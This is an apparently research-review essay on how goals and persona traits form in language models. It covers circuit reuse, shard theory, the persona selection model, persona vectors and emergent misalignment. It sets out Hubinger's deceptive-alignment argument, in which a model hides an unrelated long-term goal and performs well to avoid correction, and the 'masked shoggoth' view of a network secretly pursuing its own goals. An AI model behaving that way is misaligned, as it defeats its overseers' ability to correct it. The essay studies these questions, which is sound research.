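Li and Subramani use "reuse" to mean that different examples of the same task share circuit components. They tracked this through the pretraining of OLMo-2-1B, counting only components that appeared in at least 95% of the examples. In the first 32 billion tokens, these components made up 44% to 67% of an average example's circuit, depending on the task. The share then fell, mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens, and stayed between 0% and 26% for the rest of the main pretraining phase.

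This decline could occur even if the model kept all its early components and learned to use different ones for different inputs. The model also performed near chance on several of the tasks for most of this period, so some of the early circuits may have been common to all examples because they weren't yet solving the task. The figures suggest that computation becomes less uniform as training continues, but they don't show how much of a later ability comes from an earlier one.

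### The baseline for a claim of reuse

If a late trait shares half its components with an early circuit, researchers should check how much the early circuit overlaps with circuits for unrelated abilities, using the same method, circuit size and mix of heads and MLP layers. An overlap of 0.5 would be ten times what random selection predicts, but below the average Li and Subramani found between different tasks.

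Ablating the shared components should also damage the late trait more than it damages unrelated abilities, and more than ablating a matched random set would. In one test of this kind, ablating the components that belonged to the addition circuit but not to another task's circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and only 25% on the other tasks.

Finally, the researchers need to show that the shared components still perform their early computation, because the same head can take on a different function later in training. The German neuron meets this requirement because it detected German before the trigrams depended on it and still does.

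## What do theories of goal formation predict if reuse is common?

Even if a network often reuses old mechanisms, its goals could form in several ways. They might develop from the skills the model was using when it earned reward, from a crude aim that formed early in training, or from the machinery that pretraining builds for imitating characters. They might also come mostly from new machinery built by reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. These views make different predictions about when a goal forms and where in the network it would be.

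### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 to explain how people come to value things. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The person's reward circuitry responds by strengthening the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke, so those thoughts become more likely in similar situations. Pope and Turner call this kind of context-triggered influence a shard, and they think human values consist of shards.

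The overview *Shard Theory* extends the idea to artificial networks. It first assumes that reward strengthens whichever computations were active shortly before it. Those computations run only on certain inputs, so reward strengthens a tendency to act in a certain way in a certain context. In a varied environment, many computations help to earn reward, so training strengthens many of them. A computation can respond only to things the network already represents. If all this is right, a trained network has many values, each with its own trigger and made from parts that existed when the reward arrived.

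A small example shows how the first premises work. Suppose an agent can move right or left, and it moves right with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂

Feature f₁ is +1 when a coin is to the right and −1 when it is to the left. Feature f₂ does the same for the end of the level. When the agent moves right and receives a reward R, a standard reinforcement learning rule changes each weight by

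Δwᵢ = η · R · (1 − p) · fᵢ

where η is the learning rate. A feature that is zero at that moment gets no change. If the coin is always at the end of the level, on the right, both features are +1 and both weights grow equally. Once each weight reaches 2, the agent moves right 98% of the time. If someone now moves the coin to the left, the two terms cancel and the agent goes each way half the time. It has learned two values, although the designers meant to teach it one.

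In a real experiment with this structure, the agent learned to head right instead of going for the coin. This is compatible with shard theory, but it shows that proxies don't always gain equal influence. If a network already has a feature for one proxy but would have to build one for the other, the existing feature may remove most of the error before the other develops, as in the three-weight model earlier.

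Shards can also combine. In the overview's example, a baby's crying brings a lollipop within reach, the baby grabs it, and the sugar strengthens both the crying and the grabbing. Over many such events, simple reflexes become parts of larger shards that can plan and influence what the learner experiences next. For example, someone who dislikes their own egotism may turn down a job at a prestigious law firm because it would make them more egotistical. An AI system that affects its own training data could similarly protect its early values.

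*Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* compares the theory with research on human learning and finds it incomplete. Learning from reward is only one kind of learning, and people get most of the concepts in their long-term plans by imitating others or being told things. There are also top-down influences, such as deciding to pay attention to a dull lecture or consciously connecting experiences from very different contexts. For example, someone may reach for juice out of habit, remember that they are on a diet, and then remember hearing that diets can be bad for mental health. Values may therefore be less tied to particular contexts than shard theory suggests. The essay doesn't claim that conscious plans usually override habits, since dieting would be easy if they did.

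The objection about imitation is even stronger for language models, which learn to imitate trillions of tokens of text before they receive any reward. By the first reward, they already have all the skills they learned in pretraining.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* raises a different objection. A collection of narrow motives does badly in a new training environment where none of them applies. If the model knows what would score well there, reinforcement learning will strengthen a more general motive that uses that knowledge. The collection is more likely to last if developers use only a few kinds of reward.

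One gap in shard theory, according to the overview, is that it has no good explanation for why people get better over their lives at working out which past action caused a problem, sometimes long afterwards and without any new reward.

If shard theory is right, a model's values, which the theory calls shards, start to form with its first rewards. We should expect to find shards in many places in the network, connected to the circuits that recognise the situations that trigger them. Shards may share feature detectors or have separate ones, so the theory doesn't predict how much their circuits overlap.

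### An early proxy that training stops correcting

Hubinger's argument about deceptive alignment also starts with proxies, but here they become long-term goals that training can no longer correct. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the edited transcript of a talk, Hubinger assumes that a model can do well in training only if it fully understands what its developers want. Such a model might have the developers' objective as its own goal, or its goal might be to find out what they want and do it. It might also have an unrelated long-term goal and perform well only so that training will leave that goal in place. All three kinds of model behave the same way in training, so Hubinger asks which one gradient descent is most likely to produce.

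Suppose first that the goals a model forms depend heavily on the path training takes. Early on, the model learns rough proxies, such as heading for the edge of the screen. Improving either the proxies or the model's knowledge of the world brings diminishing returns, so gradient descent improves both at once. The model therefore comes to understand the training process while its proxies are still imperfect. It then knows more about what the developers want than its behaviour reflects, and any change that puts this knowledge to use will lower the loss.

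Training could get a model to do what its developers want by perfecting its proxies, but that takes many small steps. Replacing the proxies with a pointer to the developers' wishes would also work, but the pointer has to be exact. An inexact one can fail in the way that a duckling that follows the first thing it sees will follow a human if one is there when it hatches. Hubinger argues that a much simpler change is to make the existing proxy long-term. A model that cares about coins forever, and understands how training works, has a reason to do what the developers want now so that it can collect coins later, and it can act on that reason using its existing ability to plan.

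After that, training has little effect on the goal. Let g be the goal and L the training loss. If the model performs equally well in training whatever g is, then

∂L/∂g = 0

and gradient descent has no reason to change g, apart from the effects of regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights.

This would be reuse in the strict sense, because the proxy forms early and persists while its function changes. At first it chooses moves directly, and later it gives the model a reason to act as though it shares the developers' goal. If the argument is right, the final goal will be in the same place as the proxy, or at least use the same representation, while the knowledge of what the developers want will be part of the model's knowledge of the world. Hubinger therefore suggests using interpretability tools early, when there is a proxy to inspect but the model isn't yet trying to hide it.

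The weakest step is the claim that a short-term proxy can easily become a long-term goal. Hubinger gives a reason to expect it but no example of a network in which it happened. The timing may also be different for a chat assistant, because pretraining teaches a model a great deal about machine learning before developers start training its preferences. Hubinger thought that the language models of the time were not yet aware that they were being trained. If a model is already aware of this when its first proxies form, there may be no safe early period in which to inspect them. Hubinger also says that the clean version of the story is almost certainly false and that real models will probably be a mixture.

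The second version of the argument assumes low path dependence, so the result depends on which solutions training favours overall. Hubinger pictures a model as a world model, a planning procedure and a goal. Every successful candidate needs roughly the same world model and planner, so candidates differ in complexity mainly because of their goals. An aligned model must encode either the developers' whole objective or an exact pointer to it. A deceptive model can have any long-term goal, including a very simple one, and work out at run time what the developers want.

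If training halves the probability of a solution for every extra bit needed to describe it, a goal that is ten bits shorter would be about a thousand (2¹⁰) times as likely. Hubinger doesn't know whether the real difference is closer to ten bits or ten thousand. Deceptive models need extra computation to reason about training, so a preference for fast solutions would make them less likely. But Hubinger expects this preference to be weak, because larger models that use more computation tend to generalise better.

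Both versions end in deception, but only the first gives early circuitry an important role. In the second, the final goal need not resemble anything in an early checkpoint. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence at the time of the talk. Someone who accepts the overall conclusion may therefore have little reason to expect the goal to come from an early proxy.

### The persona selection model

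In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining builds machinery for simulating many personas, and that post-training adjusts one of them, the Assistant. Predicting a story, speech or forum discussion requires modelling the people involved. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, for example, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. When developers reward a particular answer in post-training, the Assistant becomes more like the kind of character who would give it. Marks and colleagues credit earlier writers with the general idea.

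They are confident that this is a useful way to understand assistants, but less sure of the stronger claim that the Assistant is the source of all the goal-directed behaviour. They give three reasons why reusing the persona machinery would be a simple way to fit the post-training data.

First, this machinery is flexible. Pretraining text contains characters who pursue all kinds of goals in varied circumstances, so a model that can simulate them can be adapted to a new goal fairly easily. Second, post-training is narrow. Nearly all of it consists of conversations in which developers reward what a helpful and knowledgeable person might plausibly write. Third, deep learning probably favours adapting an existing mechanism over building another one for the same purpose. Marks and colleagues compare this to the forelimbs of vertebrates, which evolution adapted from the same set of bones in a common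 ancestor instead of developing a second, independent set in the same animal.

The dispute over whether post-training teaches models anything new also matters here. Marks and colleagues cite further evidence on both sides. Models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in their pretraining data, but small models trained on hard chess puzzles seem to acquire new abilities.

The third reason assumes the reuse hypothesis, and the forelimb example illustrates that hypothesis but doesn't show that it holds for neural networks. The second reason matters more than it first appears to, because in the toy model an old mechanism kept a new one from growing only when the old one left almost no error. If simulating a helpful person is enough to satisfy the developers, little error will be left to train anything else. If the simulation falls short, a preference for existing mechanisms may only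 delay the new one.

The comparison also allows for large changes. A whale's flipper and a human arm have the same basic bones, but a flipper can't pick things up. Post-training could likewise start with a human-like persona and end with something unlike any character in the pretraining data. The resulting model would still reuse the persona machinery, but knowing how human characters behave would help much less in predicting its goals.

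The model predicts that the capacity to pursue goals forms in pretraining, that post-training makes a particular set of goals the default, and that these goals use the same representations as the goals of characters in a story. Persona directions test the last prediction most directly. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) adds suggestive evidence. It reports that probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, detect emotional content as well in base models as in instruction-tuned ones. The information was therefore present before post-training, though this alone doesn't show that the Assistant's behaviour depends on it.

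Post-training also gives models the ability to recognise their own writing, which base models lack, according to *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026). One post-trained model needed only a sentence or two to do this. The paper interprets the ability as recognition of the Assistant character, so it could be an extension of the persona machinery rather than a sign of a separate agent.

### From "operating system" to "masked shoggoth"

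Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about how much of an assistant's agency lies outside the persona. On the "operating system" view, the network is a neutral simulation engine with no goals of its own, and all the agency belongs to the characters it simulates. Understanding the Assistant would then be enough to predict what the system will try to do.

On the "router" view, post-training also builds a simple mechanism for choosing between personas. Suppose developers reward a model for keeping users engaged. It might learn to switch personas whenever a user loses interest, until one regains it. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if none of the personas had that goal. Such a router would probably be unsophisticated, and its "goal" would be fairly easy to guess from the training reward.

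On the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a fictional alien creature, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only to achieve them. Its behaviour could therefore change completely in unusual circumstances, and studying the Assistant would not reveal why.

An experiment described by Marks and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell these views apart. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose the model's next task. Heads meant a dice problem of a kind the model prefers, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks, it systematically favoured the side that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave each side a probability of about 50%.

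The model was writing the user's words, so its preferences clearly affect more than the Assistant's lines. Supporters of the shoggoth view can explain this by saying that the network itself has acquired the preferences, and supporters of the operating system view by saying that the Assistant's traits have spread to the other characters. Marks and colleagues don't think the experiment settles the matter. But outside the chat format, post-trained models usually continue text much as base models do, and they count this as evidence against strong shoggoth views. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without any chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and completed the file.

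### Can reinforcement learning build goals from scratch?

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any characters to imitate. Marks and colleagues point to networks that started from random weights and became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go without seeing any human games. The designers of those systems supplied a search procedure, though, so part of the planning was built in.

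Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares, provides a cleaner example. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent built without a search procedure or a model of how its actions would affect the puzzle. They found representations of plans in its activations, followed the plans as they formed, and showed that changing them changed what the agent did. The plans emerged in training at the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computing time. Its learned method resembled a search that works forwards from the current position and backwards from the goal at once. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also found plan representations that influence behaviour in a network of this type.

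This is good evidence that training can build planning machinery, but these networks had no older machinery for pursuing goals to reuse, so the results don't show what happens when training starts from a language model that can already simulate people making plans. In that case, training would probably build new machinery only if reusing the old machinery left substantial error.

*I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a forum essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), accepts the persona selection model as roughly right for current systems. But it argues that a model that becomes superintelligent through reinforcement learning will have to extrapolate beyond every persona it has learned, because pretraining data contains no text by a superintelligence. The model's values will then depend on how reinforcement learning extends those personas, and that process is very different from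 the way people learn and reflect.

The essay also points out that much of a model's reasoning has little to do with personas. A simple reasoner proposes an answer, writes "wait", proposes a different one, and eventually picks the best. This needs circuits for avoiding repetition and for comparing answers with the question. A persona can affect which answers the model proposes and which it picks. For example, a friendly robot making coffee won't choose a plan that involves kicking a baby out of the way. Reinforcement learning may make the model far better at proposing and comparing answers than any human character could be.

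One commenter replied that models become more capable gradually, so the motives that developers reward throughout post-training would probably persist. On this view, the model never suddenly has to guess what a superintelligence would want. Another commenter noted that humans who made themselves vastly more intelligent would have no examples to follow either.

New reasoning circuits would not be enough to show that a model has new goals, because a very capable reasoner could still take its goals from the Assistant persona. The circuits may not be entirely new, either, since the backtracking direction that Ward and colleagues studied was already in the base model. Reuse could therefore be very common even if the persona selection model leaves out much of what drives an assistant.

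Marks and colleagues accept that their case may weaken. Post-training can probably teach some things from scratch, so greatly expanding it would give non-persona agency more opportunity to form. They think personas might fit badly if developers trained models on very unfamiliar work, such as interpreting industrial sensor data or directly running hundreds of factories. However, developers expanded post-training substantially in 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not find that the persona selection model became a worse guide to behaviour. Text about earlier assistants also enters the pretraining data and gives later models a richer AI character to build on.

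*The behavioral selection model* likewise predicts that imitation will matter less as reinforcement learning increases. Pretraining still has a strong influence. If heavy reinforcement learning does create new goals, they should form late and depend partly on components that do little to simulate characters.

### Telling the theories apart

Good behaviour in training is compatible with all four theories. *The behavioral selection model* shows that a model could earn the highest possible reward because it seeks reward, has a long-term goal that reward helps it achieve, or has a suitable mixture of narrower motives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that these motives can lead to radically different behaviour after deployment. It also acknowledges an important omission: a model may change its motives by reflecting on them. Shard theory does cover reflection, which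 it describes as shards looking for a common rule that serves each of them in its own context.

Developers could offer a model a large, credible reward for doing something harmful. A model that seeks reward should accept, while one protecting a long-term goal should refuse to avoid suspicion. But an Assistant with good values would refuse too, so researchers would also need to look inside the model or vary its training. The theories can also overlap. For example, the computations that reward strengthens in a language model may include parts of a persona.

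| Theory | When a goal forms | What training builds it from | Where it would sit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shard theory | Gradually, from the first rewards | Skills and feature detectors active when reward arrived | In many places, connected to the circuits that detect each trigger |
| Early proxy (Hubinger, high path dependence) | Early, becoming long-term once the model understands training | The proxy and existing planning ability | In the proxy's original representation, apart from knowledge of what developers want |
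| Persona selection model | The machinery in pretraining, the default goals in post-training | Machinery for simulating characters | In representations shared with characters in text |
| New machinery | Late, during heavy reinforcement learning | New circuits, perhaps with general reasoning skills from pretraining | Partly in components that do little to simulate characters |

The next table gives one observation for each pair. Any test that involves ablation also needs the matched controls described earlier.

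| Pair | Observation that would tell them apart |
| --- | --- |
| Shard theory and early proxy | Ablate the components behind a goal in one context. Under shard theory, goals in other contexts should mostly survive. Under the proxy account, the same goal should weaken everywhere. |
| Shard theory and persona selection | Train one trait in one narrow context. Under shard theory, the change should stay close to its triggers. Under persona selection, other traits of the same kind of character should appear too. |
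| Shard theory and new machinery | Remove the familiar triggers but leave the outcome achievable. Shards should become less active, while general goal-directed machinery should find another way to the outcome. |
| Early proxy and persona selection | Start from one base model and vary only the proxies that early reinforcement learning rewards, then give every copy the same later training. Lasting differences that follow the proxies, and not any character they imply, would favour the proxy account. |
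| Early proxy and new machinery | Take the goal's direction from an early checkpoint and use it to steer the final model. A specific effect on the final goal would favour the proxy account. If the goal instead depends on components that formed late, that would favour new machinery. |
| Persona selection and new machinery | Change the active persona while the model works on a long task. Under persona selection, its goals should change with the character. Under the other account, some goals should stay the same whichever character is active. |

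## Are an assistant's traits built on representations from pretraining?

The persona selection model predicts that an assistant's traits use representations from pretraining. The most direct test is to check whether a trait's direction from an early checkpoint can still steer the finished assistant.

### How to compute a persona vector

Runjin Chen and colleagues developed persona vectors for post-trained models. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to base models in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. Because a base model only continues text, the researchers could not instruct it to act evil as they could an assistant. Instead, they described a character named Alex who wants to cause harm, and then began a sentence for the model to continue, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet". They also wrote a matching set of descriptions in which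 Alex is kind and ethical.

The model continued both kinds of text. A second model scored each continuation from 0 to 100, once for whether it showed the intended trait and once for whether it made sense, and the researchers kept those that passed 50 on both. They then averaged the activations at one layer over the words the model had written:

v = mean activation in evil continuations − mean activation in kind continuations

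The subtraction removes most of what the two sets have in common, such as Alex and the wallet. To steer, they changed the activation vector h at that layer as follows:

h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

Dividing v by its length, ‖v‖, leaves only its direction. The typical length of an activation vector at that layer is μ, so c sets the length of the push as a fraction of μ. For three of the four traits, c was 0.5, or half the typical length. Without this scaling, a push of the same length would be strong at one checkpoint and weak at another, because the activations' length changes a lot during pretraining.

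### From early pretraining to the finished assistant

Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied the method to 17 checkpoints of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model. They studied evil, impoliteness, humour and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The first usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, or 13 billion tokens. That is only about three to five times as many tokens as the induction circuit took to form in the models Olsson and colleagues studied. The directions may have formed sooner, because the method works only once a model can write coherent text.

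The effects were visible very early in pretraining. After 21 billion tokens, the base model continued a sentence about Alex's business competitors with a vague remark about making things nobody else could make. With the evil vector added, it wrote that the only way to get rid of them was to kill them. Evil was steerable almost from the start, while humour was barely steerable even by the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues think simple traits that are common online form first.

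Steering a model strongly in any direction might disturb it, so the study also tested random directions and vectors computed after randomly shuffling the labels on the evil and kind continuations. Both had effects near zero, and the real vectors' effects were three to ten times larger. These controls covered only base checkpoints, so they are better evidence that the vectors appear early than for what happened afterward.

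Vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished assistant, although later vectors generally had larger effects. Post-training changed how strongly the model responded to them. Training the model to imitate good answers weakened the effect of the impoliteness vector, which makes sense because the example answers are polite. The effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors weakened mainly in the next stage, which trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning then made little further difference.

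The evil vector had a larger effect after the imitation stage than before it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that traits are easier to extract from instruction-tuned models, but that explanation fits poorly because every vector in the comparison came from a base checkpoint.

They conclude that pretraining sets the persona and that post-training "only tunes its volume". The transfer is good evidence that the assistant still responds to an old representation, but weaker evidence that post-training changed nothing else. For example, a new refusal mechanism could counteract the evil vector without changing how the model represents evil.

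### What a cosine similarity of 0.3 means

The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining, which corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. If both vectors have length 1, the early one splits into two perpendicular parts:

early vector = 0.3 × final vector + 0.95 × a perpendicular vector

The overlap is far above chance, since two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of zero. But only 9% of the early vector's squared length lies along the final direction. The assistant may respond only to that small part, or the perpendicular part may also carry information about the trait. Steering with each part separately would help show which.

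Two vectors can also differ this much within a single model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted three evil vectors from the final base model, one from descriptions of Alex, one from dialogues and one from short stories. The similarities between these vectors were all below 0.5, yet each vector made the model more evil in tests that used the other formats. In dialogues, the vector from stories raised the evil score by 25.5 points, compared with 18.8 for the vector from dialogues. The model therefore seems to have many directions that can produce evil behaviour, and an early vector doesn't have to match any particular one to be effective.

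This makes the result a fairly loose example of reuse at the level of representations. Vectors from neighbouring checkpoints were very similar, so the direction seems to have rotated gradually rather than disappeared and re-formed. What it represented also changed somewhat, with sadism becoming more common among the evil continuations early in pretraining.

A replication on Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model with different training data, gave mixed support. The earliest available checkpoint, taken after 210 billion tokens (1.4% of pretraining), already yielded usable vectors. Early vectors for sycophancy and impoliteness mostly still worked in the finished assistant, but vectors for evil from before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion pretraining tokens had almost no effect on it.

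Apertus's vectors drifted less over pretraining than Olmo 3's, yet its early evil vectors didn't transfer, so closeness to the final direction doesn't reliably predict transfer. A weak push may be part of the explanation, since c in the Apertus assistant was 0.3 for evil, compared with 0.5 for sycophancy and 0.7 for impoliteness. A stronger push might have revealed an effect. Evil, the trait that matters most for safety, transferred from early pretraining in only one of the two models.

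### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied the Assistant's character as a whole. They had three post-trained models answer questions in 275 roles and averaged each model's activations for each role. These averages varied most along a direction with bards, ghosts and other theatrical characters at one end and professional roles such as reviewer and consultant at the other. The roles fell in much the same order along this direction in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The models' default character was very close to the professional end.

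Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over all the roles. Steering a model away from the Assistant end made it more likely to take on another identity completely. When Qwen 3 32B was told to act as an economist, it still identified itself as a language model from Alibaba, but with steering it gave São Paulo as its birthplace.

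Two tests suggest that the axis predates post-training. In the first, Lu and colleagues took the answers that the post-trained Gemma 2 27B had written in each role and ran them through its base model. The main directions of variation were nearly identical in the two models. The base model therefore distinguishes between these characters in a similar way when it reads, although close agreement is less surprising because both models were given the same text.

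The second test used the axis extracted from post-trained models to steer the corresponding base models of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B as they continued phrases such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant end led to completions that described therapists and consultants more often and people with a religious purpose less often. It also made the models use words such as "friendly" and "kind" more often when describing a speaker's character.

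This comes close to exaptation, because the direction that represents helpful people in the base model also separates the assistant's default identity as an AI from the other characters it can play. But Lu and colleagues tested only finished base models, so the direction could have formed late in pretraining, perhaps partly from text about earlier chatbots.

They also showed that the assistant's own movement along the axis matters for its behaviour. Their method, activation capping, applies this rule, where v is the axis scaled to length 1 and τ is a threshold:

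h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activations lie towards the Assistant end. If it falls below τ, the rule raises it to τ; otherwise the rule changes nothing. Lu and colleagues tested capping on prompts that give the model a harmful role to elicit harmful answers. Capping several layers reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering average performance on tests of ability. Ordinary steering shifts the activations all the time, but capping acts only when they leave their usual range, so this result is better evidence that leaving that range contributes to the harm.

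### A villain's features in a misaligned assistant

Fine-tuning can change an assistant's character much more than the training examples seem to require. Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model trained on insecure code may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in GPT-4o after training on incorrect advice in any of several fields. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

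Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on pretraining text, to find out what had changed inside the model. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after the harmful training and steered the model with each one. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text responds mainly to quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed such answers. Several of the other strong features responded to sarcasm.

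Wang and colleagues think the narrow training strengthens these features because a villain is more likely than a helpful expert to give bad advice. Strengthening a villain feature therefore lowers the training loss, but it also makes the model more likely to behave like a villain in other ways. Something similar happened in the three-weight model earlier in the report, where an existing feature removed the error before a new one had time to grow.

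Reinforcement learning also caused broad misalignment, even though the reward was only a single number for each answer, which carries much less information than a full example of bad advice. As with the abilities that appear after very little training, the reward more plausibly selected something the model already had than specified a whole malicious character. Misalignment was also easy to reverse in a model trained on insecure code, where training on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misaligned answers.

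The feature sometimes became active before the misbehaviour was measurable. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, its activity had risen but the misalignment score was still zero. This is useful for monitoring, but an active villain feature doesn't by itself show that a model behaves like a villain.

### Only a few features matter, and not all of them work both ways

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) examined four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made 17% to 35% of the models' answers to general questions misaligned. Depending on the model and layer, only 7% to 27% of the features changed their activity at all under either harmful or harmless fine-tuning, and a small fraction accounted for most of the change.

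The researchers chose 126 promising features by reading descriptions of what activates them. Steering with 25 of these, or 20%, caused misalignment. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a feature that responds to attempts to bring out an "evil" version of an assistant made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, more than any of the harmful training did. Steering with features picked at random from those whose activity had changed most almost never caused misalignment, and a larger change in activity didn't predict a larger effect.

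In the reverse test, subtracting one feature from the misaligned versions of Gemma 2 reduced misaligned answers to about 1%. But the features that best caused misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently remove it when subtracted. Adding a feature can therefore produce a trait even if the model doesn't rely on that feature when it otherwise shows the trait. Experiments that only add a direction, including the transfer of early persona vectors, can't rule this out.

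Vetter and colleagues also looked for text that might have formed these features. Among a million web documents, those that activated the features most included stories about villains and passages about domination. Training the models on these human-written documents didn't produce coherent misalignment. The researchers then had a language model write new questions and answers inspired by the documents. After training on these, up to about 10% of answers were misaligned, compared with about 4% in the same model when the questions and answers were inspired by random documents.

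One proposed interpretation is that fine-tuning connects an existing persona to the assistant's role rather than creating a new one. The question-and-answer format would then help because it makes that connection directly. The format's effect could also come from wording typical of language models, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

The features existed before the misalignment, but some may have formed in post-training rather than pretraining, because the four models had already gone through post-training when the harmful fine-tuning began. This is particularly plausible for a feature that responds to attempts to get around an assistant's rules. The web documents came from a public substitute for the models' unknown pretraining data, so they can't establish when the features formed.

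### Traits from characters in stories

If the Assistant shares representations with human characters, changing how a model writes those characters should sometimes change the Assistant too. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tests this with 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the person asking becomes rude, and the helper starts giving subtly harmful advice. After training on the stories, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with users who became rude and in none with users who stayed polite. When it was trained on harmless stories alone, it gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

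Preferences carried over even when no character expressed them in words. In one set of stories, the helper's body language suggested that they liked spreadsheets and disliked giving emotional support. Another set reversed this, and the helper gave good advice in both. When another model, Kimi-K2.6, then had to choose between the two kinds of task, it picked spreadsheets 66% of the time after the first set and 16% after the second, compared with 43% after neutral stories. The first set also made it choose logic puzzles more often, although the stories didn't include any.

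The Assistant copied some characters more than others. In one experiment, helpful characters began talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The Assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. The researchers swapped the animals in half of the runs, in case one was easier to learn. When a system prompt made the model dismissive, the pattern reversed, so the model had learned both habits and linked each to a type of character. Most of these results also held in a base model.

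The researchers argue that simple word patterns can't explain this, because the same trigger led to different habits depending on the model's current character. The results support a shared representation of character, but they also complicate the persona selection model. Talking about bees is an arbitrary habit that probably didn't belong to any persona in the pretraining text, so later training must have added it. That training would have connected the habit to an existing representation of helpful people.

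The evidence is behavioural, so it doesn't show which components or directions the Assistant shares with the characters. In most of the experiments, the model wrote the stories as the Assistant, in reply to a user's request, which may have helped the traits spread. Versions without the chat format gave similar results, but in the base model the effect was substantially weaker when the stories were mixed into a larger amount of ordinary text.

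### What post-training seems to add

In a coin-flip test that Marks and colleagues ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the base model usually gave each side a probability of about 50%, which is correct for a fair coin. The post-trained model favoured the side that led to the Assistant's preferred task, which made its predictions less accurate. This is evidence that post-training introduced something new.

Marks and colleagues found something similar when they gave the same model the beginning of a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, with no user or assistant in the text. The model always changed the subject instead of continuing the instructions. One possible explanation they discuss is that post-training taught the model to predict, in general, a world in which things go the way the Assistant would like.

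Neither result shows how much of the mechanism is new. The base model can presumably represent both tasks that depend on the coin, and perhaps also how a decent person would feel about them. Post-training may only have connected that judgement to the prediction of the coin, as reasoning training seems to have connected a direction already in the base model to backtracking in the model that Ward and colleagues studied. Researchers could test this by extracting a direction for a decent person's preferences from the base model and removing it from the post-trained one. If the model then predicted a fair coin again, the preference would depend on a representation from pretraining.

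*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports an internal difference between the Assistant and ordinary characters. The researchers looked for features in Gemma 3 4B that were active when it answered normally, played a role or wrote a story. The roles kept many of the Assistant's features and added others specific to the character. The features that most clearly made text sound like an AI assistant were still active in the roles in the middle and later layers, but not in the stories.

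So this model seems to play a dog or a teacher partly as the Assistant, but it writes story characters differently. This counts against treating the Assistant as just one character among many. But Danilov and colleagues discarded features that were about equally active in all settings, which removed much of what the Assistant and the story characters might share. They also studied only the finished model, so the Assistant's features could have come from either phase of training.

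### Are old features easier to find?

Direct comparisons of base and post-trained models find few new features. Marks and colleagues cite a comparison in which fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. Such features often relate to refusals, false information, questions about the model's emotions or the format of a chat. But a few features can have a large influence, as the single feature in Gemma 3 showed, and refusal is central to how an assistant deals with harmful requests.

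These counts also depend on the tool. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads two models at once and gives each feature one direction per model. If a feature's direction in the base model has almost no length, the feature looks new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) examined 3,176 features that looked new and found that most weren't. The standard training penalty had shrunk their base-model directions even though the base model represented the same information. In a crosscoder with a different rule for limiting the number of active features, most of the features that looked new really were.

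That error exaggerates how much is new, but researchers may also underestimate it. Marks and colleagues warn that reused representations may be easier to interpret than ones that form from scratch in post-training, so researchers may mostly find the reused ones. Suppose an assistant relies on 100 old features and 100 new ones, and a tool identifies 80 of the old and 20 of the new. Old features would then appear to make up 80% of the total, when the true figure is 50%.

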